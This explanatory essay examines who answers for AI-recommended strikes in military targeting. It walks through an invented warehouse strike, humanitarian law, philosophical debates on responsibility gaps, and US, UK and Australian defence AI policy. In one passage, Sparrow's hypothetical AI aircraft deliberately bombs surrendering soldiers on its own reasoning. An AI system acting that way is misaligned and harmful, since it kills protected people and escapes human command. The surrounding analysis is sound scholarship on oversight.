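# Accountability for AI recommendations in decisions on the use of force and sovereignty

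## What is an AI recommendation in a decision on force, and what is an accountability gap?

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information and recommend targets, threats or actions to a person, who decides. Armed forces use such systems to find possible targets in surveillance data, rank them by importance and propose ways of attacking them. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In war, that duty has traditionally followed the chain of command, so a commander who orders an attack answers for it. An AI recommendation complicates this because many people have shaped it before the commander sees it, some of them civilians who worked on the software years earlier, and the commander may be unable to find out why the software produced it. If a strike then hits a school, as a US strike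 did in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and nobody has to answer for the harm, there is an accountability gap.

Computerised decision aids are decades old. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program applies a fixed rule and returns the same answer for the same input, so an officer can check the calculation. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and it is often hard to trace how they reach an output. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that a system may describe (flag a vehicle in an image), predict (forecast where troops will move) or prescribe (nominate a target or a course of action). Only the last is a recommendation in the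 everyday sense, though a filter that leaves an analyst with ten images out of a thousand also shapes the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose cases include the US programme Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, and they find many instances where it appears to weaken it.

### One target through the cycle

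The targeting cycle is the military process of setting objectives, developing and approving targets, striking, and assessing the result. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine of November 2021, divides it into six phases, and the US doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), has much the same six. In practice the phases overlap and repeat. An example with an invented target shows where software can be used, though few armed forces are likely to have it at every point.

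A coalition is at war with a neighbouring state whose drones keep hitting its airfields. The target will be a warehouse on the edge of a port town, with a bakery across the road. In phase 1, the coalition's commander sets the objective of reducing the drone attacks and signs guidance on what kinds of targets staff may propose and who may approve them. Software contributes little in this phase, and Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for such high-level objectives as still mostly an aspiration.

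The software does most of its work in phase 2, target development. An image-recognition model compares successive satellite pictures and detects lorries at the warehouse every night. A second program combines that finding with phone locations, intercepted radio traffic and the site's entry in the target database, the official record planners use of sites and their military function. The entry lists the warehouse as disused, which makes the lorries look odd. The combined score crosses a threshold, so the system nominates the warehouse as a probable drone workshop and ranks it fourth among sixty sites. An analyst looks through the evidence and opens an electronic target folder.

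Under *JP 3-60* the commander may now ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target by checking that the site matches its description in the folder. Vetting is optional and reserved for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may also have a civilian use. Whatever the agencies reply, the commander keeps the authority to strike and all of the risk. In the next step, target validation, a board decides whether attacking the warehouse would serve the objective and comply with the law. Operations, intelligence and legal staff advise the board, which in NATO's version is chaired by the commander or a delegate. (Validating a system, by contrast, means testing whether software does what its users need in the conditions in which they will use it.) If the board agrees, the warehouse goes on the target list. Schools, hospitals and embassies belong on a separate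 no-strike list.

In phase 3 planners match weapons to the target. A program recommends dropping one guided bomb at three in the morning, based on its prediction that the street will be empty then. Certified analysts estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. In the US system, if the expected harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In phase 4 the commander approves the final list of targets in order of priority. NATO requires formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, above all in phases 2 and 4, and an investigator would later want these records. In phase 5 the aircrew receive their orders, confirm the target and attack. In phase 6 software compares pictures from before and after the strike and reports a collapsed roof. An analyst signs the battle damage assessment, a military review,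 done in stages, of what a strike hit and what effect it had.

So at least five people or groups had the power to stop this attack after the software nominated the warehouse. Most of them will have seen the folder, but few will have seen the satellite pictures. They also had time, because this was deliberate targeting, with a known target and a planned strike. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up during current operations, typically within the present 24 hours, and staff may strike such a target with less detailed information about it.

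### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan and carry out an attack, whatever software they use. Three of its rules govern the choice of targets.

The principle of distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. Attackers may not direct an attack at civilian objects, or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Under NATO doctrine, attackers who doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Whether the warehouse is a military objective depends on what the lorries are carrying.

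Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a genuine military target, if the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No fixed number of losses counts as excessive, and under *JP 3-60* a casualty estimate alone does not settle the matter. The test concerns what the attacker expected before the attack, so the actual losses do not by themselves show whether it was proportionate.

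Precautions are duties of care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and timing to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. NATO expects attackers to rely on the facts they have and on those they should reasonably have obtained, such as the fact that bakers start work at three in the morning.

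None of this prohibits an attacker from relying on automated tools. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that this reliance must be limited, because human agency must remain in targeting decisions. States have not agreed where the limit lies.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. It operates only at the point of attack, whereas decision support can be used throughout the whole cycle. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Users of an autonomous weapon must therefore make their legal assessment before activating it, and that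 assessment may no longer hold when the weapon fires. Users of decision support make theirs with the output in front of them, but they risk relying on it too heavily.

The same weapon system can recommend targets in one mode and engage them itself in another. The US Patriot missile system detects and selects a target, then leaves an operator to engage it in manual mode or engages it unaided in "auto-fire" mode.

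The line between recommendation and decision can also shift without anyone changing the system's settings. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and haste makes it worse. An operator who has to clear a hundred nominations in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story produced with the AI Now Institute, presents a fictional example. A program scores a man at seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review social media posts, call records and camera sightings. He or she cannot verify the machine translations, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. The unit's command then signs off. Every formal step is in order, including human approval, though the story is meant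 as a warning and is not evidence of how often such things happen.

Blanchard and Bruun describe a system in this position as a de facto autonomous weapon, because the operator oversees it only nominally and approves its output passively. They name three factors that make this condition more or less likely. The first is the setting, since a mistake is likely to do less harm in an area without civilians than in a town. The second is how the system is connected, because an operator has less chance to reconsider when the software is linked to a weapon than when it runs on a separate screen. The third is how authority is organised, including who may approve an attack, under what conditions and with how much automation. Their example is Israel's Habsora system, which reportedly recommends targets in Gaza. Humans formally authorise the strikes, but the arrangement reportedly favours rapid cycles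 with little to slow the move from recommendation to attack. If they are right, we can learn rather little from a product's label about who is deciding.

Diplomats have nevertheless built their talks around the label "autonomous weapon". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. Blanchard and Bruun wrote in June 2025 that decision support had no multilateral forum of its own.

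### Decisions that concern sovereignty

The warehouse strike took place during a war that had already begun. A sovereignty-relevant decision is a state's decision to use force against another state, or to respond to a suspected attack or intrusion. For example, an early-warning program might classify a radar track as a cruise missile from across the border and recommend destroying the launcher, leaving the defence minister six minutes to decide. Or a power grid might fail, and software that compares malicious code with earlier samples might attribute the intrusion to a neighbour's military intelligence, so that the cabinet must decide whether to retaliate. Allies may also become involved, since NATO has said that a severe cyberattack could lead it to invoke Article 5, its mutual-defence clause.

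Ministers or heads of government sign these decisions, and a further body of law applies. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Targeting staff meet the same boundary in routine work. *JP 3-60* gives the example of a weapon that could neutralise a target but that planners must rule out because the target is in a country where they have no authority to use lethal force.

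### Five stages, and the people at each

Work that shapes a recommendation starts well before the targeting cycle. A fuller account of who might have to answer for it covers five stages, from drawing up the requirement to the inquiry after a strike. The last column of the table assumes that the lorries at the warehouse were carrying fish.

| Stage | Work | People | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
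| Design | Setting the requirement, choosing the model, fixing the score at which it nominates a site | Programme officials, the supplier's engineers | Engineers set the threshold low so as to miss nothing |
| Data | Collecting and labelling examples, keeping the target database up to date | Intelligence agencies and other data owners, labellers | Nobody changed the entry "disused" when a fish merchant moved in |
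| Validation | Testing the system against its users' needs and conditions | Testers, legal reviewers, the official who accepts the system into service | Testers tried the model on desert bases and never on a port |
| Operational use | Running the system, checking its output, approving and carrying out attacks | Analysts, legal advisers, commanders, aircrew | The analyst looked at the score and passed over the pictures |
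| Post-operation review | Establishing what the strike hit, why, and what should follow | Damage assessors, investigators, courts, legislators | Assessors recorded a collapsed roof and never asked about the bakery |

Operational use covers the first five phases of the cycle. Review starts with the sixth and may go on for years. Data work continues throughout, because a database that was right in spring can be wrong by autumn. Blanchard and Bruun use the established term "many hands problem" for the resulting difficulty. Decisions by many people at many points shape the system's behaviour, and no single decision need look like the cause.

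### Four ways of being responsible

In the case of the fish merchant, "who was responsible?" has at least four meanings, and they can have different answers.

The engineer who set the threshold, the clerk who left the entry unchanged, the analyst, the commander and the pilot all caused the harm, in the sense that the strike would probably not have happened without them. But a person is morally responsible, and can fairly be blamed, only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or ought to have known, what was at stake. The pilot, flying against a target that a board had approved, may have had neither that knowledge nor a realistic chance of getting it.

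Legal liability depends on which body of law applies. A state can owe reparation for what its forces did even if no individual committed a crime, while a criminal court will usually require proof of what the accused knew or intended. Being made to answer for a strike is different from being liable for it. A commander who did nothing wrong may still have to explain the strike to an inquiry, and the explanation may clear the commander's name. This requires an inquiry with power over the people it questions. It also requires traceability, meaning records from which investigators can reconstruct how data led to a recommendation and then to a decision.

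A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm, because nobody had enough control or knowledge. An accountability gap exists when nobody is made to answer for a harm, whether or not someone was responsible for it. If the analyst knew that the database entry was out of date but approved the target anyway, and the coalition then kept the file secret, there is an accountability gap but no responsibility gap. If everyone took proper care and the model failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, there may be a responsibility gap, but the coalition can still open its records, explain the strike and compensate the bakers' families. Better records and stronger inquiries would help in the first case, but they would not make anyone at fault in the second. Philosophers dispute whether AI ever creates a responsibility gap.

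## Does AI leave harm for which nobody is responsible?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem, using examples such as a lift, a Mars rover and a robot dog. He starts with ordinary products such as a candle. A man who burns down his house with one is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man could not have expected it. Instructions for use, even unwritten ones, give an operator control over a device because they make its behaviour predictable. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no fixed behaviour, so its maker cannot predict what it will pick up from its surroundings and its operator has no specification to rely on. If the machine is a neural network, nobody can read off what it has learned, because the information is spread across a large table of numerical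 weights.

The argument can be set out in four steps. The third is an assumption that *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* lists separately in its summary of the debate.

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. With some learning systems, neither the makers nor the users have that control or knowledge.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
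4. Therefore, when such a system causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible for it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds it unsatisfactory to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes a passage in which Sparrow writes that we could insist on blaming the officer, but the officer would then sometimes be held responsible for acts he could not control.

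Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame and concludes that using them would be unethical.

### When a person approves the output

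Both papers are mainly about machines that act by themselves. The software in the warehouse example only nominates a target, and the argument is weaker when a person has to approve the output.

The commander in that example could have prevented the bombing by refusing, which is more control than anyone has over a learning lift. Matthias considered having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea as trivial because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. He was discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Armed forces do have experts, and they want the software largely for its speed and volume. But Matthias also says that supervision fails if the machine has information the operator lacks or works too fast for a person to follow, and either can happen in a targeting cell. A commander who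 has only a score and half a minute lacks a kind of control that he would have with the pictures and an hour to study them.

The knowledge requirement is harder to assess, and the answer depends heavily on whether it includes what a person ought to have known. The commander needs to know whether the warehouse is a drone workshop, not how the model combined lorries with phone records, and a picture of men unloading fish might have settled that. A commander who could have checked but did not is at fault. One who had no means of checking still knew that nobody had verified the output, and we can blame them for attacking on that basis. If everyone took proper care, the commander is no more at fault than one who believed a convincing informer.

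It makes some sense to ask whether we could blame Sparrow's aircraft itself, because it has something like motives. That reason doesn't apply to a program that scores buildings, which has no motives.

Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval for each use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He did not expect this requirement to last, because the military pressures that favour building autonomous weapons also favour removing human approval, which slows the weapons down.

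### Blame for deploying the system

Sceptics about the responsibility gap blame whoever decided to use a system that would make errors, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. He thinks that error rates don't help, because a statistic cannot rule out any single error. But knowing the error rate makes deployment a deliberate risk. An official who accepts a targeting model knowing that it gets one warehouse in twenty wrong can foresee that it will make such an error, even without knowing which warehouse will be affected.

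Some writers look for the responsible person in the military hierarchy. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the problem can be solved within the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. If a defence minister did this, there would be someone to question and dismiss. This would close an accountability gap but not the responsibility gap, because a promise to take the blame does not put the minister at fault for an error the minister could not have prevented.

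Other philosophers ask who must explain and justify a machine's behaviour, which is a less demanding question than who deserves punishment. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) counts Himmelreich and Tigard among them. On this approach, an official would have to explain the decision to deploy the system.

Deployers are harder to blame when they have been careful. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* gives the example of a company using recruitment software that a trusted independent organisation has certified as free of bias. In rare situations, the software still discriminates against applicants with a particular combination of gender and race. It is then difficult to hold the developers or the company responsible, even indirectly.

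Simpson and Müller accept that such cases occur but deny that they are a special problem. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise the argument in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates this if the risk, both overall and to each person, is as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison comes close to assuming what is in dispute, since it is unclear whether we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges. The comparison seems even weaker for targeting, because people who live near a bridge can also cross it, whereas the bakers in the port town get nothing from the coalition's software.

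The sceptics therefore have a good answer when someone skipped a check or accepted a poorly tested model, but not when everyone was careful. Some of the remaining dispute is about concepts. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace it to an older disagreement about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment. Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

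### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already divided the problem into four parts. They also pointed out that any of the four can arise without machine learning, because large bureaucracies have long produced harm that no individual could have prevented.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. One example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, two software companies, the regulator and the drivers whose data went into the system may all have contributed, yet each may have a legitimate excuse. People who can expect to be excused have less reason to take care. Victims are also less likely to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

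A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another, whether or not anyone has done wrong. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to explain the diagnosis to a patient. In the warehouse case, if a colleague asked why the site ranks fourth, the analyst could answer only that the system put it there.

The public accountability gap concerns officials who owe an explanation to a parliament, a court or the public. Its cause is often organisational. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from the officials who handled cases to programmers and data analysts, many at private companies that do not disclose how their products work. In several US states, contractors could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that allocated welfare benefits.

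The active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. In the paper's military example, personnel with a new AI-based weapon know that they must obey international law, but they use the weapon illegally because their training was poor or they cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

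Each gap needs its own remedy. Software that explains a ranking might help the analyst answer a colleague, but it would do little for an officer who is afraid to contradict a general. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new technical or legal tools will be enough "solutionism". They recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control". As Zeiser explains it, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and somebody along the chain must be willing to take responsibility for the system and understand it well enough to do so.

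### Whose decision was it?

Zeiser, who writes about decision support in general rather than weapons, identifies a problem that can remain even if we know whom to blame, which he calls an attributability gap. A decision is attributable to a person if it reflects that person's own value judgements, as when a lenient judge gives lenient sentences. His example is Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants. She does not know how it weighs experience against education, or how it treats a declared commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendation, values she has never endorsed influence the choice, which makes the decision less her own. This is true even if the software has every fact right. It is also true if the software's values happen to match hers, because she cannot endorse them without knowing what they are.

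Zeiser considers three remedies. Users could learn what values the system contains and endorse them, or they could adjust the system to match their own. Alternatively, the software could only describe the situation and leave the recommendation to a person. A program might flag a mole as potentially cancerous, and the doctor and patient would decide whether to remove it. But descriptions also depend on values, because someone had to decide what counts as a positive case, which data to collect and which errors to tolerate.

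The warehouse system has the same feature. Its engineers chose a low threshold, which meant accepting more false alarms to find more workshops. That is a judgement about how to weigh civilian lives against the risk to the airfields, and the commander who approved the strike may not have known that anyone had made it. Under Zeiser's approach, the commander would set, or at least approve, the threshold when issuing guidance at the start of the targeting cycle.

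Commanders have always depended on the judgement of their staff. Zeiser grants that nobody can avoid such dependence, since we all rely on scientists and witnesses whose methods we have not examined. But he argues that many choices in machine learning are unusually hard for a user to discover because they follow the designers' intuition rather than a written method. He regards attributability as a matter of degree and thinks a gap's importance depends on how much individual judgement matters to the decision. A commander can still be blameworthy for relying carelessly on values that are not their own.

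### The comparison with human error

In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defended autonomous weapon systems (AWS) by comparing them with soldiers. His argument is quoted here from Bo's reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. A normally reliable missile may malfunction and kill civilians, or a soldier may attack a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank. Neither case is a crime, so nobody is punished. Heller argues that the accountability gap from autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

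Bo agrees that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. Criminal law in this area mainly addresses intended harm, and governments have often lacked the will to pursue unintended harm. She cites Hathaway and Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears in an ordinary targeting process. The specialist who estimated the casualties feels that the commander pushed for a low figure, while the commander believes that the information was good. Everyone can then blame the deaths on an intelligence mistake. Bo suspects that the word "mistake" often hides failures of the whole process, and she expects AI to add more layers where this can happen.

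She also rejects the comparison itself. Most armed forces that adopt AI intend people and machines to work together, so few errors are purely human or purely mechanical. People choose the training data and the assumptions, and the output then shapes what other people decide. One source told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. If such a strike kills the wrong man, it is hard to say whether Heller should count the error as human or mechanical. There are also no good statistics on human error in targeting, and states have not agreed what error rate would be too high. An error rate measured on one sample of data may also not hold in the next battle.

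This is a strong objection to Heller's expectation that the gap will shrink. It is equally an obstacle to showing that AI has widened the gap, because that also requires a figure for human error. Heller is still right that an unpunished death does not by itself show that the software created a gap. Bo answers that we should try to reduce the existing gap instead of using it as the standard.

Bo also warns against closing the responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. As aircraft became more automated, control moved from pilots to machines, but studies of some accidents found that blame stayed with the pilots. Courts could likewise blame the operator of a targeting system. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with such a system.

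### Tracing who did what

Vincent Boulanin, who directs the AI governance programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said in an interview for Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* that states have agreed in UN talks that humans must retain responsibility for autonomous weapons, because machines cannot answer for violations of the law. According to the article's summary of his position, states remain responsible for unlawful acts and individuals can still be prosecuted, but both kinds of responsibility become harder to establish in practice.

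The article gives four reasons. Lawyers disagree about how some rules apply to autonomous weapons, and AI's unpredictability worsens existing disputes about who is responsible. Many people take part in developing and using the systems, and investigators may be unable to trace an incident back to any of them because the model is opaque. Boulanin was speaking of autonomous weapons, but the number of people involved and the model's opacity cause the same difficulty with decision support.

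He thinks digital logs could help trace conduct to particular people, though he cautions that the practical implications are poorly understood. A complete log of the warehouse strike would show that the entry in the target database was marked "disused" and that the analyst never opened the pictures. To hold anyone responsible for either fact, an investigator would also have to know whose job it was to update the entry and whose job it was to look at the pictures.

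## Whom do defence institutions make responsible at each stage?

Armed forces establish who is responsible through policy documents that assign duties to particular offices. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have published documents detailed enough to compare with the five stages from design to post-operation review. The documents differ most over software that only makes recommendations. British and Australian policy covers such software, but the main US directive covers it only when it is part of a weapon system. The program that nominated the warehouse might therefore fall outside US rules altogether.

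### The United States

The main US document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous weapons and of semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system.

The last exclusion matters most for decision support. If the warehouse program runs on a computer at headquarters and an analyst passes its nominations to an air wing, the program is not obviously a weapon, and the directive's duties do not apply to it. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank them, as long as an operator decides which to engage, so the directive would cover the same model if it were built into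 the control station of an armed drone. The directive relies on a separate military dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", so it is open to argument whether the term includes a program that feeds several weapons over a network. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them.

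The directive's strictest check is a senior review of autonomous weapons, in which three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at each stage. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. Before approving use, they must confirm that lawyers have completed their review, that operators can understand the controls, and that someone is monitoring changes in the system's data and surroundings. Prototypes also need the second review before operational use.

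Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and the ranking model in the drone's control station would be too. The programme would only have to record why the exemption applied. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called on the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

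Other duties apply to both kinds of weapon. The heads of the military departments, such as the Secretary of the Army, must have systems tested in realistic conditions, arrange legal reviews and certify that operators have been trained. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether programmes under the office's oversight were tested well enough. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or field, must use each system as its designers intended and testers approved, with appropriate care and within the law of war.

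In February 2020 the department also adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The principles cover the department's AI capabilities in general, so they would apply to the warehouse program wherever it ran, but they do not name any office. Directive 3000.09 tasks the Chief Digital and AI Officer and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering with turning them into concrete, testable requirements. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway sets out how the department is to apply the principles.

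### Which US rules still bind

The Trump administration, which has renamed the department the Department of War, changed direction in 2026. On 9 January the department issued three memoranda that the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as setting an "AI-first" agenda. The memorandum containing the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) made military AI dominance the goal. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy leaves out the ethical principles. The strategy does not expressly withdraw the department's long-stated preference for human control, but Defense One warned that commanders might interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

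Most of the duties the strategy gives to named people concern delivery. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the leaders of the strategy's seven priority projects must demonstrate progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A new Barrier Removal Board also meets monthly, and GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that it can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive some of its testing rules. The two officials who receive the monthly demonstrations are responsible both for speed and for deciding when to slow down, because one is also a senior reviewer under the directive and the other grants waivers from it.

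In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether the department had issued an update. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best guide to the rules that bind the department.

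The directive also repeats the ethical principles in full and requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with both the principles and the implementation pathway. The principles are therefore binding for weapon systems as long as the 2023 version stands. For a stand-alone targeting program, they depend on the 2020 memorandum, whose status under the new strategy is uncertain. The Department of the Air Force lists the responsible AI guidance on its website, but this does not settle whether officials must follow it.

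The June memorandum may eventually fill the gap for decision support, because it also orders a policy on the use of AI in national security systems generally. Its section on accountability makes commanders and heads of agencies answerable "at every level of command" for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but those obligations do not cover targeting.

The department has been more exact about software that AI helps to write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that makes developers fully accountable for any code they produce with AI. Development teams must treat such code as unverified and record the models and significant datasets they used. If an engineer had used an AI tool to write part of the warehouse program, the team would have to keep a record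 of it. The instruction does not cover what the finished program recommends.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its policy in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The policy explicitly covers decision support, including software that proposes courses of action, allocates tasks or plans logistics, as well as programs that recognise objects in surveillance images. Under the policy, the operator is not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. Each defence organisation must identify a responsible person for every factor that contributes to the result. Its examples include the correctness of the data used in machine learning.

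Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO, who makes sure that its AI projects have ethical checks in place. All had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which summarises the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) refer to an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", probably an earlier name for the same post. The later title arguably fits better, because a RAISO is responsible for whether the checks exist, not for the outcome of a particular strike.

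Who must approve a project depends on the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the Second Permanent Secretary (a senior civil servant at the ministry) or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each organisation's board sends the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, which must be supported by auditable evidence. If a system in service behaves unacceptably, its users must take it out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level.

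JSP 936 distinguishes compulsory requirements ("must") from good practice ("should"), and some of the rules most relevant to recommendations are only good practice. These include identifying other sources of information when software advises an operator, and having a subject expert check output that supports an important or risky decision. If the analyst in the warehouse case had worked without either safeguard, nobody would necessarily have broken a compulsory rule.

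JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, often does not specify who must carry out its compulsory duties, such as assuring the origin of data, monitoring performance and setting out who is ultimately accountable for each use of a system. The ministry explains that its organisations vary too much for a fixed list of roles, and leaves each Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to create suitable ones. The covering note also describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how they will.

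### Australia

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes an identifiable official, called the Accountable Officer, answerable for a system in its current state at every point in its life, from research to decommissioning. This might be a design authority early on and a capability manager once the system is in service. Officials can delegate tasks but not this accountability, and nobody can transfer it to a machine. The policy applies to all AI in the armed forces and most of the defence department, including tools that inform commanders' decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, follows its own framework.

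When a system moves to the next stage, the department must document the change of Accountable Officer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. Earlier officials remain accountable for the decisions they made. If testers had tried the warehouse model only on desert bases and its documented limitations included this, the officer in charge at the time of the strike could not easily claim ignorance.

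That officer would probably be a manager who never reviews individual targets. The policy makes the Accountable Officer answerable for the outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions, but it also makes every official accountable for their own contribution, which would include the commander who approves an attack. It does not explain how these two responsibilities relate. After a mistaken strike, the manager could point out that the commander made the final decision, and the commander could reply that the manager had accepted the model.

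### The promises behind national policy

The Australian policy implements three international commitments, none of which is legally binding. The 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in the Netherlands, produced the Call to Action, and the 2024 summit in South Korea produced the Blueprint for Action. The third commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Separate talks on a possible treaty concern autonomous weapons.

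The Political Declaration has a much wider scope than Directive 3000.09. According to a US account of it on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, military AI includes decision support systems, payroll systems and software that combines surveillance data. The United States has thus made an international promise about a category of software that its own directive largely excludes. The 2020 principles could supply the missing domestic rule, which is one reason their uncertain standing matters.

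A state that breaks such a promise may face criticism from other states, but it has not broken the law. The promises can still have an effect when a government turns them into orders to its own staff, as Australia has done by requiring a named officer and a documented hand-over.

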